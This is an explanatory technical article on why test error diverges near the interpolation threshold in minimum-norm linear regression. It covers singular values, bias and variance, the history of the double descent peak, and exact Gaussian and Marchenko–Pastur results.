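# Why test error diverges near the interpolation threshold in linear regression, and what universality results say about it

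## Least squares, the minimum-norm fit and the interpolation threshold

Linear regression predicts a number, called the label, by multiplying each number in a list of inputs, called features, by a coefficient and adding up the results. Least squares, the usual way of choosing the coefficients, minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training data. If nothing else constrains the coefficients, error on new data is highest when the number of training samples is about equal to the number of features, and it can grow without bound there. The error is lower with either fewer or more samples. Machine-learning researchers call this curve double descent. Its peak is at the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model first has enough coefficients to fit every training label exactly.

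### The set-up

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, set the problem up in the standard way. There are n training samples, each with a vector x of p features and a label y, and the labels obey

y = xᵀβ + ε

where β is a vector of p true coefficients, unknown to whoever does the fitting, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the features. The ratio γ = p/n counts coefficients per sample. Below γ = 1 the problem is underparametrised, above it overparametrised.

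The n feature vectors form the rows of the n × p feature matrix X, and the n labels form the vector y. A coefficient vector b gives the predictions Xb on the training set, and least squares minimises ‖y − Xb‖² over b.

The rank of X is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. The largest number of linearly independent columns is the same, so the rank is at most the smaller of n and p. X has full rank when its rank equals the smaller of the two. This happens with probability one if the samples are drawn independently from a distribution with a density, but it may not happen if some features duplicate others.

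For any matrix X, there are perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space, and matching perpendicular unit directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of label vectors, such that X sends each vₖ to sₖuₖ. The stretch factors sₖ are the singular values of X, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. Each sₖ² is the sum, over the training samples, of the squared component of x along vₖ, so a singular value near zero marks a direction in which the training data hardly vary.

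The pseudoinverse X⁺ undoes this stretching wherever it can. It sends uₖ back to vₖ/sₖ for every nonzero sₖ, and it sends to zero any part of a label vector that lies outside the span of those uₖ. For a square invertible matrix it is the ordinary inverse. Applying it to the labels gives the estimate

β̂ = X⁺y = Σₖ (uₖᵀy / sₖ) vₖ

with the sum running over the nonzero singular values. The division by sₖ is where the trouble near the threshold starts.

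### One solution, or a whole family

Suppose n ≥ p and X has full rank. Then any change to b changes at least one training prediction, so the squared error is strictly convex and has a single minimizer, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which equals X⁺y. When n > p, some training error usually remains because there are more equations than unknowns. When n = p, X is square and invertible, so exactly one coefficient vector gives zero training error.

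When n < p, there are fewer equations than coefficients. If the data matrix has full rank, b can move in p − n independent directions without changing any training prediction, so the exact fits form a flat surface of that dimension. For example, with a single training sample x = (1, 2) and label 5, every b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). On a new input (2, −1), these three predict 10, −2.5 and 0. Choosing among them requires a criterion other than training error.

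Minimum-norm least squares chooses the least-squares solution with the smallest Euclidean length. In the example, this is (1, 2), which has length about 2.24, while the other two solutions considered have lengths 5 and 2.5. The pseudoinverse always gives the minimum-norm solution, because X⁺y is a linear combination of the training feature vectors. Any other least-squares solution differs from X⁺y by a vector perpendicular to all of them, and is therefore longer.

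People often get the minimum-norm fit without asking for it, for example by letting the penalty in ridge regression shrink to zero. Ridge regression minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where the second term penalises large coefficients. In the formula for β̂, the penalty replaces 1/sₖ with sₖ/(sₖ² + nλ). As λ shrinks to zero, this factor returns to 1/sₖ wherever sₖ is positive, and the directions with sₖ = 0 keep a coefficient of zero. The limit is therefore the minimum-norm fit, which is why that fit is also called ridgeless regression. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) describes the same limit in the language of neural networks, where the penalty is called weight decay. It describes the exact fits as a valley in the error surface, where an infinitesimal weight decay picks the point with the smallest norm.

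Gradient descent from b = 0 also converges to the minimum-norm least-squares solution if the step size is small enough. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, so the coefficients stay in the space spanned by those vectors. Hastie and colleagues show that with a step size of at most one over the largest squared singular value, the iterates converge to a least-squares solution, and only the minimum-norm one lies in that space. Bös and Opper had derived the pseudoinverse endpoint in the 1990s, in *Dynamics of Training*. Starting at zero matters because gradient steps cannot change any component of the initial coefficients orthogonal to that space.

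### Excess risk, bias and variance

Training error is zero for every fit beyond the threshold, so it cannot be used to compare them. A more useful measure is the excess risk, which is the expected squared prediction error on new data minus that of the best possible predictor. Here the best predictor is xᵀβ, with error σ², so the excess risk of β̂ is the average of (xᵀβ̂ − xᵀβ)² over new inputs x.

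Now hold the training features fixed and imagine drawing the label noise afresh many times. The fits scatter around an average fit. Bias is the excess risk of that average fit, variance is the further error that the scatter contributes, and the two add up to the expected excess risk. For the minimum-norm fit, Hastie and colleagues give

bias = βᵀΠΣΠβ

variance = (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features (which have mean zero), Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is its estimate from the training data, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Π is the projection onto the directions that the training data miss altogether.

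When n ≥ p and the data matrix has full rank, the data span every direction, so Π and the bias are zero and all the excess risk is variance. When n < p, the data give no information about the part of β in the p − n directions they do not span. The minimum-norm fit sets that part to zero, which introduces bias.

The formulas are simplest for whitened features, which have been transformed linearly so that Σ is the identity. The bias is then at most ‖β‖² for any training set. The variance is σ² times the sum of 1/sₖ² over the nonzero singular values, which has no upper bound. So in a correctly specified model, an error that grows without bound must come from the variance, the part of the excess risk caused by fitting noise in the training labels.

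### The shape of the curve

When the number of samples n is fixed and the number of features p grows, test error typically falls at first, as the new features capture more of what determines the label, then climbs to a peak at p = n and falls again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example. It uses 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fits minimum-norm least squares to N random nonlinear functions of each image. Test error and the norm of the coefficients both peaked at N = 10,000, where the fit had no predictive ability for classification. With many more features, the fit beat the best of the models with fewer than 10,000 features. The peak appeared at the same place on two other image datasets, a speech dataset and a text dataset.

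The second fall in test error accompanies a shrinking coefficient norm. Once p exceeds n, adding a feature cannot increase the norm of the minimum-norm fit, because the old coefficients, with a zero for the new feature, still fit every label. The norm usually decreases because, as Hastie and colleagues put it, the same fit can spread over more columns. In a one-dimensional toy problem with 10 data points, Belkin and colleagues measured a rescaled coefficient norm of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

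If the features are fixed and the training set grows, the test error again peaks at n = p, so over some range additional samples make the predictions worse. In *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, Skurichina and Duin describe this for a classifier built on the pseudoinverse. As the training set grows, the error falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum where the sample size equals the dimension, and then falls again. A plot of error against n is called a learning curve, and a plot against p is called a feature curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, warns against confusing the peaks in the two, but notes that the same instability can produce both. Newer papers use the terms sample-wise double descent (in n) and model-wise double descent (in p).

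The initial fall in test error occurs less reliably than the peak. In the simplest case that Hastie and colleagues analyse, the model is correctly specified and the features are independent with equal variance. Below γ = 1, the bias is zero and the variance increases with γ, so test error rises all the way to the threshold. Test error falls at first only if the added features carry signal that the smaller model lacked.

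The threshold is at n = p only if X has full rank. If some features are copies of others, X can fit arbitrary labels only once its rank reaches n. Having several outputs does not move the threshold for least squares, because each output gets its own p coefficients. Accordingly, test error in the ten-class MNIST experiment peaked at N = n. In a neural network the outputs share weights, so the number of outputs does affect the threshold. When Belkin and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, they found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), one for each of the ten label entries of each image.

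### A short history of the peak

Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, samples tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 by least squares. As the degree increases, the error falls, peaks and falls again. Trefethen dates the first half of this curve to 1901, when the Runge phenomenon entered the literature. In this phenomenon, the fitted polynomial has huge oscillations between the sample points near the ends of the interval. The example contains no noise, so a peak does not require errors in the labels. Instead, the part of the function that the polynomials cannot represent acts as noise.

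In machine learning, the record goes back to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier studied classifiers trained with the pseudoinverse at the French company Thomson-CSF. *A brief prehistory of double descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) reports that they demonstrated double descent in learning curves on artificial data. Their conference paper of the same year, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, connected the poor generalisation with the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which is close to the modern explanation.

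Physicists then worked out the theory. Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, in particular settings with the number of inputs going to infinity, the pseudoinverse solution improves as n moves away from p in either direction. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a linear model that learns from another linear model, the "teacher". Without noise, the error has no peak. It declines steadily as examples accumulate and reaches zero at n = p, although the training time needed diverges there. With noise, the error diverges as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs. This noise disturbed the weights during training but not the labels. Their 1992 paper, *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, extended the analysis to errors in the training examples.

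Statisticians working on pattern recognition found the same peak in a classifier equivalent to minimum-norm regression. Raudys and Duin analysed this classifier in 1998, and in 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data that Loog and colleagues consider quite similar to the famous curves published later.

Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019. They suggested that earlier researchers might have missed the pattern because classical statistics usually works with a small, fixed set of features, richer models are almost always regularised, and the peak is narrow enough to fall between the model sizes that people try. Loog and colleagues objected in a letter that earlier researchers had not missed it, and listed the papers. They added that some of the same early studies had found no peak for the linear support vector machine,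 a classifier with a different loss function, so the effect is not a general property of linear models. The published reply, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), is subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". Attributions still vary. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes a seemingly similar peak in least squares as well known for decades, while *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) credits a 1995 work by Opper and a 2020 paper by Advani and colleagues as forerunners.

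### The peak and the wider claim

Loog and colleagues were right about the peak, but Belkin and colleagues had made a broader claim. They argued that the curve reconciles textbook advice against overfitting with the success of very large neural networks, because models far beyond the threshold often outperform the best model below it. The peak can occur even when these larger models do not perform better.

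In linear regression, the benefit of adding features beyond the interpolation threshold depends on how the true coefficients align with the feature covariance. In the simplest setting of Hastie and colleagues, the error falls after the peak, but its minimum is always on the underparametrised side. If the true coefficients line up with the directions in which the features vary most, the error can keep falling as p grows and reach its minimum at extreme overparametrisation. Under their assumptions, and in the limit where n and p grow together, the divergence on the n > p side depends on neither the true coefficients nor the feature covariance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats double descent as compatible with the bias-variance decomposition and rejects the interpretation that larger models always generalise better.

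For deep networks, the peak is also harder to find than the 2018 experiments might suggest. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, possibly because stochastic gradient descent and early stopping suppress it. Belkin and colleagues had warned that early stopping hides the peak. They also estimated that to interpolate ImageNet, a set of about a million images in a thousand classes, a network might need around a billion parameters, more than many networks for that dataset had at the time.

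In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report a rigorous account of linear regression and a few related models, in which the estimator's variance diverges near the point where the empirical covariance matrix becomes singular. They say a complete theory of nonlinear deep networks is still elusive.

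## How a small singular value inflates the coefficients and the test error

For a fixed training set, the peak in test error near n = p follows from the singular values of the feature matrix X. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and requires no assumption about how the features are distributed.

### The error of the fit on a fixed training set

Substituting y = Xβ + ε into β̂ = X⁺y splits the fit into two parts:

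β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, labels them signal and noise. The matrix X⁺X projects onto the row space of X, which is the space that the training feature vectors span, so the signal part is whatever portion of β lies in that space. Subtracting β gives the estimation error

β̂ − β = X⁺ε − Πβ

where Π, as before, projects onto the directions that the training data miss, and is zero when n ≥ p and X has full rank.

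The noise part equals Σₖ (uₖᵀε / sₖ) vₖ. Suppose the label errors are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance σ². Then uₖᵀε has variance σ² for every k, and the coefficient error along vₖ has variance σ²/sₖ². The cross term between signal and noise averages to zero, which leaves

E‖β̂‖² = ‖X⁺Xβ‖² + σ² Σₖ 1/sₖ²

where the average is over the label noise only. The signal term is at most ‖β‖², so any unbounded growth in the coefficients has to come from the noise term. One singular value of 0.01 adds 10,000σ².

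A new input x turns the coefficient error into a prediction error. Averaging the square of xᵀX⁺ε over the noise and over new inputs gives the noise-induced error:

σ² tr((X⁺)ᵀΣX⁺) = σ² Σₖ (vₖᵀΣvₖ) / sₖ²

This is the previous section's variance formula, written as a sum over the directions vₖ. The numerator vₖᵀΣvₖ is the mean squared component of a new input along vₖ, and sₖ²/n is the same mean over the training inputs. Each direction contributes σ²/n times the ratio of the first to the second. If the ratio is 1 in all p directions, the total is σ²p/n. A direction with a ratio of 1,000 contributes as much variance as 1,000 directions with a ratio of 1.

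The true coefficients do not appear in this expression. In *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, Holzmüller (2020) notes that the noise-induced error is the same for every target function and equals the whole excess risk when the target is zero. If the noise variance differs between inputs but is always at least σ², the expression is a lower bound on the noise-induced error.

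The ratio also shows when a small singular value is harmless. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres divides that column of X by 1,000 and may create a tiny singular value, but it shrinks the same feature in new inputs too. For n ≥ p the two effects cancel exactly. Holzmüller shows that the noise-induced error is then σ² times the sum of the inverse squared singular values of the whitened feature matrix, whatever Σ is. For p > n this expression is only a lower bound, because the minimum-norm rule depends on the units. A small singular value is therefore harmful when the training data vary much less along its direction than new inputs do.

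### A line through two neighbouring points

Let X have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The first feature is a constant and the second is a measurement t, so least squares fits the line through two points, at t = 0 and t = 0.1. The inverse of X has the rows (1, 0) and (−10, 10).

If the second label has an error of 0.1 and the first has none, multiplying by the inverse gives a coefficient error of (0, 1). The intercept is right, but the slope is off by 1, ten times the label error, because the line must rise an extra 0.1 over a distance of 0.1.

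The singular values of this X are about 1.416 and 0.071. The sum of 1/sₖ² is 201, and the smaller singular value accounts for 200.5 of it. If the points were at t = 0 and t = 1, the sum would be 3.

The effect of a label error depends on its direction as well as its size. For the small singular value, u is roughly (−0.71, 0.71), which corresponds to the difference between the two labels, and v points almost exactly along the slope coefficient. An error of 0.1 on both labels therefore raises the intercept by 0.1 and doesn't change the slope, whereas errors of −0.1 and 0.1 change the slope by 2.

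The test error also depends on where the new inputs lie. If they are spread evenly between the two training points, from t = 0 to t = 0.1, the error due to noise is about 0.67σ². If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is about 68σ². The fitted line is the same in both cases, but most of the inputs in the second case lie outside the interval between the training points.

### Three ingredients in the same direction

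Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Demystified*, give the general version of this example. Leaving aside the part of β that the training data miss, the prediction error at a new input x is

Σₖ (1/sₖ) · (xᵀvₖ) · (uₖᵀe)

where e holds the label residuals, meaning whatever the best possible linear predictor leaves unexplained in the training labels. With a correctly specified model, e is just the noise ε. For a term to be large, three ingredients have to coincide in one direction k:

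- a small singular value sₖ
- residuals with a component along the matching uₖ
- a test point with a component along vₖ

Removing any one of the three factors removes the divergence. If every nonzero singular value is at least some c > 0, the sum is at most ‖x‖‖e‖/c. The kth term is zero, however small sₖ is, if the residuals have no component along uₖ or the test point has no component along vₖ. Schaeffer and colleagues removed the factors one at a time on real data, and the divergence shrank or disappeared each time.

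Two of the three conditions are nearly always met in practice. Independent noise of equal variance has the same expected size along every uₖ, and test points from the same distribution as the training points vary along every direction in which the features vary. So whether the test error becomes very large usually depends on the singular values.

An adversary can manipulate the other two factors. *Double Descent Demystified* describes pushing test inputs along the vₖ with the smallest singular value, which sharply raises the squared error. It also describes training sets whose residuals point along the matching uₖ. These raised the fitted model's test error by one to three orders of magnitude without changing its training error.

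### Why small singular values appear near n = p

Take n ≤ p first, and let dⱼ be the distance from the feature vector of sample j to the span of all the other samples. If X has full rank, then

Σₖ 1/sₖ² = Σⱼ 1/dⱼ²

The left side is the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, the inverse of the Gram matrix of inner products between samples. Random matrix theorists call this equation the negative second moment identity. *Random matrices* (2008) gives a short proof, and *From the Littlewood-Offord problem to the Circular Law* (2008), a survey, notes that undergraduate linear algebra is enough to prove it.

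The proof starts from column j of X⁺, which is the coefficient vector wⱼ that the minimum-norm fit produces when label j is 1 and all the other labels are 0. This vector lies in the row space, is perpendicular to every other sample because those predictions must be 0, and has inner product 1 with sample j. So wⱼ points along the part of sample j that is perpendicular to the span of the other samples. That part has length dⱼ, so wⱼ must have length 1/dⱼ, which grows as dⱼ shrinks. The squared lengths of the columns of X⁺ therefore sum to Σ 1/dⱼ², which equals Σ 1/sₖ² when written in terms of the singular values.

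An error εⱼ on a single label therefore adds a vector of length |εⱼ|/dⱼ to the coefficients. This vector must change the prediction for sample j without changing the predictions for the other samples, so it can only point along the part of sample j that is orthogonal to them. That part has length dⱼ, so the smaller dⱼ is, the longer the added vector must be. In the two-point example, the distances are 0.1 and about 0.0995, and the sum of 1/dⱼ² is 100 + 101 = 201.

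For n ≥ p, the identity holds with columns in place of rows, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) states both versions for square matrices. Here dⱼ is the distance from one feature's column to the span of the other features' columns, and σ²/dⱼ² is the variance of that feature's coefficient. This variance is large when the feature is nearly a linear combination of the others on the training set, which statisticians call collinearity.

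When n ≤ p, the other n − 1 samples span n − 1 of the p dimensions, so sample j has only p − n + 1 dimensions in which to differ from them, and just one when n = p. If the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, the squared distance from sample j to that span averages p − n + 1. *Around the circular law* (2011) notes that for entries with finite variance, the squared distance concentrates sharply around that average, provided many free dimensions remain. This suggests a rough estimate of n/(p − n + 1) for the sum, and by the same reasoning p/(n − p + 1) when n ≥ p.

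With 1,000 features, the estimate is about 1 at n = 500, 9 at n = 900, 90 at n = 990 and 1,000 at n = 1,000. Beyond the threshold, it falls to about 91 at n = 1,010, 10 at n = 1,100 and 1 at n = 2,000.

These figures are too low close to the threshold. With one or two free dimensions, the distance d is often close to zero, and the rare tiny distances dominate the average of 1/d². For Gaussian features, that average is infinite whenever n and p differ by at most one. *Revisiting CUR Perturbation Analysis* (2026) derives this from the column version of the identity.

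Even at n = p, most directions have singular values far from zero. *Random matrices* uses the identity to show that, for large square random matrices, the i-th smallest singular value is at least a constant times i/√n, except for the very smallest ones. The largest are of order √n. So a small fraction of the directions accounts for almost the whole sum.

### One sample at a time

Nakkiran works out exactly what a single extra sample does. If n < p and the new feature vector x lies at distance d from the span of the existing samples, the sum Σ 1/sₖ² increases by

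(1 + ‖(Xᵀ)⁺x‖²) / d²

which is always positive. Start the two-point example with the sample (1, 0) alone, where the sum is 1. Adding (1, 0.1) increases it by 2/0.01 = 200. From n = p onwards the effect reverses. Each further sample adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which can only shrink the inverse, so the sum goes down. A third point at t = 1 brings it from 201 to about 2.2.

Therefore, for any sequence of samples, as long as X keeps full rank, the noise contribution to the squared coefficient norm rises with each added sample up to n = p and falls afterwards. Transposing X gives the same result for features added one by one to a fixed training set. Neither result requires a probability distribution for the features.

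The height of the peak depends on the data. If p samples of length √p were all perpendicular to one another, every singular value would be √p and the sum would be 1. An experimenter who controls the inputs can arrange this, but random sampling practically never produces it. In Nakkiran's example, p − 1 samples lie along different coordinate axes, each with length p, so all the singular values equal p. Adding one sample with standard Gaussian features lowers the smallest singular value from p to about 1 or less. With p = 1,000, the new sample has a length of about 32, but the component that adds a dimension to the row space typically has a length of only about 1.

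Far from the threshold, random samples behave much more like the perpendicular ones. When n is much smaller than p, independent feature vectors of length about √p are nearly perpendicular, so all the singular values are near √p. When n is much larger than p, the columns are nearly perpendicular and have length about √n, so the singular values are near √n.

The test error can still peak away from n = p, because it depends on all three ingredients and the sum Σ 1/sₖ² captures only one of them. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, give two simple examples with a peak at n > p. They postulate that the peak's location depends on the eigenvectors of the sample covariance as well as its spectrum.

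### Targets without noise

If the labels are an exact linear function of the features, ε is zero and the estimation error reduces to −Πβ. Small singular values still occur at n = p, but there is no noise for them to amplify. For n ≥ p the fit recovers β exactly, however small the singular values are. For n < p the norm of the fitted coefficients never exceeds that of β. Adding a sample never shrinks the row space, so Πβ, the part of β outside it, never grows. With whitened features the excess risk is ‖Πβ‖², so it never rises with n.

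If the target is not linear in the features, the test error can diverge even when the labels contain no noise. Let β now be the coefficients of the best linear predictor and e its residuals. The algebra above then holds with e in place of ε. Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues stress in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* that these residuals can be entirely deterministic. They had in mind a 2023 finding by Henighan and colleagues, who saw double descent in small nonlinear autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and remarked that there was no label noise. Residuals that the model cannot represent are a plausible explanation, but the derivation covers only linear regression, and its extension to autoencoders rests on intuition.

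Suppose the target is 0.1·sin(5πt), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight-line fit over the whole range has a slope of about 0.02. But a line fitted only to the points at t = 0 and t = 0.1, where the labels are exactly 0 and 0.1, has a slope of 1. A flat target would give the same line if the second label had an error of 0.1.

The sine target's residual behaves differently from independent label noise as the two points move closer together. Noise makes the slope error grow in proportion to one over the spacing, whereas with the sine target the fitted slope approaches the derivative at t = 0, about 1.57. Neighbouring inputs have nearly equal residuals, so hardly any of the residual lies along the weak direction, which is the difference between the two labels. This cancellation largely disappears in high dimensions, where random samples have no close neighbours and a weak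 uₖ combines the labels of many unrelated samples.

Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, work this out for Gaussian inputs and a target that is a nonlinear function of xᵀβ. They split the target into its best linear part and a remainder uncorrelated with the features. In the limit of large n and p, the remainder behaves like independent noise and adds to the test error in proportion to its variance. Their derivation uses a statistical physics method that relies on an unproved assumption about the form of the solution, but simulations agreed closely with the results. By their formula, the remainder for a cubic target has two-thirds the variance of the linear part, so a linear fit to noise-free cubic data should have the same kind of peak as a fit to linear data with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5.

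Missing features also act as label noise, and in the simplest case this equivalence holds at finite size. Hastie and colleagues consider a regression that uses only some of a set of independent features with unit variance. Let r² be the squared norm of all the true coefficients and κ the fraction of r² from the included features. The omitted features add a term to each label that is independent of the included features and has variance r²(1 − κ), so the effective noise variance is σ² + r²(1 − κ). If the omitted features correlate with the included ones and everything is jointly Gaussian, the included coefficients absorb the part of this term that the included features predict, and only the rest acts as noise.

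Adding informative features lowers the effective noise, but when the number of features p equals the number of samples n, the small singular values amplify whatever noise remains. A plot of test error against p therefore peaks at p = n even with noise-free labels, unless the first n features capture the whole target.

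## Exact results for Gaussian features

The sum Σ 1/sₖ² varies across training sets. For Gaussian features, its average over all training sets has a simple formula, which gives the average test error and coefficient norm. We first assume that the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the covariance matrix Σ is the identity and the noise-induced error is σ² Σ 1/sₖ².

### The average over training sets

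When n ≤ p, Σ 1/sₖ² = Σ 1/dⱼ², where dⱼ is the distance from sample j to the span of the other n − 1 samples, so we only need to average 1/dⱼ². That span is independent of sample j, and the space perpendicular to it has p − n + 1 dimensions. A standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes, so dⱼ² is the sum of the squares of p − n + 1 independent standard Gaussian variables. It therefore has a chi-squared distribution with p − n + 1 degrees of freedom.

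The squared distance t has a chi-squared distribution with k = p − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so its density is proportional to t^(k/2−1) e^(−t/2). Dividing the density by t lowers the power of t by one, and integrating gives an average of 1/(k − 2) for 1/t if k is at least 3. For k = 1 or 2, the integral diverges because the density does not approach zero as t does. Each of the n samples therefore contributes an average of 1/(p − n − 1), or infinity when p is n or n + 1.

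For n ≥ p, the same argument applies to the columns of X, whose entries are also independent Gaussians. The average noise-induced error is therefore

σ²p/(n − 1 − p) for p ≤ n − 2

∞ for p = n − 1, n or n + 1

σ²n/(p − 1 − n) for p ≥ n + 2

The distances dⱼ give the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which are 1/dⱼ². For Gaussian features, this matrix follows the inverse Wishart distribution. Breiman and Freedman computed the case p ≤ n in 1983, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) extended it to p > n. Holzmüller repaired a small gap in the latter proof. Within one of the threshold, the off-diagonal entries of the inverse appear to have no well-defined mean, so one cannot average the whole matrix and then take its trace. Averaging the distances avoids this problem.

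The previous section replaced dⱼ² by its mean to get the rough estimate n/(p − n + 1). The exact average is n/(p − n − 1). The two are nearly equal when p = 1,000 and n = 500, but at n = p − 2 the exact average is three times the estimate.

The bias takes less work. The row space of X is a random n-dimensional subspace with no preferred direction, so on average it contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of β. The minimum-norm fit loses the rest, which gives an average bias of ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) for n < p and zero for n ≥ p. The fitted coefficients keep the part inside the row space and add the noise term:

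E‖β̂‖² = ‖β‖² · min(1, n/p) + average noise-induced error

The table gives values for p = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1. The standard deviation measures how much the noise-induced error varies between training feature matrices.

| n | Bias | Mean noise-induced error | Standard deviation | Mean squared coefficient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.8 | 10.9 |
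| 98 | 0.02 | 98 | infinite | 99 |
| 99 to 101 | at most 0.01 | infinite | undefined | infinite |
| 102 | 0 | 100 | infinite | 101 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 2.01 |

At n = 90, dropping 40 samples at random would cut the average excess risk from 10.1 to 1.52. Doubling the training set to 180 would cut it to about 1.27.

The standard deviations come from the known variances and covariances of the inverse Wishart entries. With d = |n − p|, the variance of the noise-induced error is

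2σ⁴ · min(n, p) · (max(n, p) − 1) / (d(d − 1)²(d − 3))

which is finite only if n and p differ by at least 4. At n = 200 nearly every training set has an error close to the mean. At n = 102 the mean is still finite, but a minority of training sets with very large errors accounts for much of it.

### Adding features to a fixed training set

In the table, the model includes every feature that affects the label. Belkin and colleagues also consider the case where D independent Gaussian features all affect the label and the model uses p of them. The formulas above still apply if we replace σ² with the effective noise variance, which is σ² plus the squared norm of the omitted coefficients.

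Their example has D = 100, n = 40, a total squared coefficient norm of 1 and σ² = 0.04, with the p features chosen at random. With no features, the model predicts zero and its average excess risk is 1. The formulas give 1.68 at p = 20, 25.7 at p = 38, 25.4 at p = 42, 1.53 at p = 60 and 0.63 with all 100 features. The error never falls before the peak, because each added feature reduces the effective noise by too little to offset the error from estimating another coefficient. Belkin and colleagues show that the largest model is still the best whenever the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). That threshold is about 1.7 here, and the actual ratio is 25.

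The order in which the features enter changes this conclusion. Suppose the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and someone who knows this adds the most useful features first. Belkin and colleagues call such a selection "prescient" and find that the best model is then below the threshold. By their formula, the excess risk is lowest with 14 features, at about 0.08, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The risk still peaks at the threshold, n = 40. So in this example, going far beyond the threshold is best only if one cannot tell which features matter.

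### Correlated features

Now let the Gaussian features have any invertible covariance matrix Σ. For n ≥ p, the noise-induced error depends only on the whitened features, as the previous section explained, so its average is the same as for independent features. The coefficient norm does depend on Σ:

E‖β̂‖² = ‖β‖² + σ² tr(Σ⁻¹)/(n − 1 − p) for n ≥ p + 2

For example, let p = 100, n = 110 and σ² = 1, and suppose half of the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01. Then tr(Σ⁻¹) is 5,050, compared with 100 if all features had variance 1. The noise term in the squared coefficient norm rises from 11.1 to 561, while the average prediction error stays at 11.1. A large coefficient norm therefore does not by itself show that the predictions are bad, since it may come only from small-scale features, whose large coefficients multiply small inputs.

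For n < p, the covariance affects the prediction error too. Whitening the features never increases the noise-induced error, but Holzmüller notes that it does not necessarily reduce the total error.

There is no equally simple finite-size formula for n < p, but Hastie and colleagues give an accurate approximation for large n and p. Let a₁, …, a_p be the eigenvalues of Σ, and find the positive number t for which the average of 1/(1 + t·aᵢ) equals 1 − n/p. The noise-induced error is then close to

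σ² t · [Σᵢ aᵢ²/(1 + t·aᵢ)²] / [Σᵢ aᵢ/(1 + t·aᵢ)²]

If every aᵢ is 1, this reduces to σ²n/(p − n). With the two groups of features from the example and n = 50, the solution is t = 10 and the noise-induced error is about 5.05σ², compared with about σ² for whitened features. The error is larger because only 50 features vary much, and there are 50 samples. The weak features keep the error from diverging, but in the strong directions the fit behaves as if it were near an interpolation threshold.

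### The proportional limit

Most theory for non-Gaussian features works in the proportional limit, where n and p go to infinity with p/n tending to γ. The values sₖ²/n are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. In this limit their histogram settles on a fixed curve, which the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. For independent features with unit variance and γ < 1, the density at u is

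√((b − u)(u − a)) / (2πγu), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

and zero outside the interval from a to b. The average of 1/u under this density is 1/(1 − γ). Since the noise-induced error equals σ²·(p/n) times the average of n/sₖ², it tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). For γ > 1 there are only n nonzero eigenvalues, the average of their inverses tends to 1/(γ − 1), and the noise-induced error tends to σ²/(γ − 1).

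The finite-size formulas have the same limits, but the Marchenko–Pastur law also describes the whole spectrum. At γ = 0.9 the lower edge a is about 0.0026, so the worst directions have an inverse eigenvalue of about 380, while the average inverse is 10. As γ approaches 1, the lower edge approaches zero and the average inverse diverges.

Adding the bias gives a limiting excess risk of

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

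‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

and the limiting squared coefficient norm is ‖β‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and ‖β‖²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) above it. These limits are not special to Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues prove them for independent, identically distributed entries with slightly more than four finite moments.

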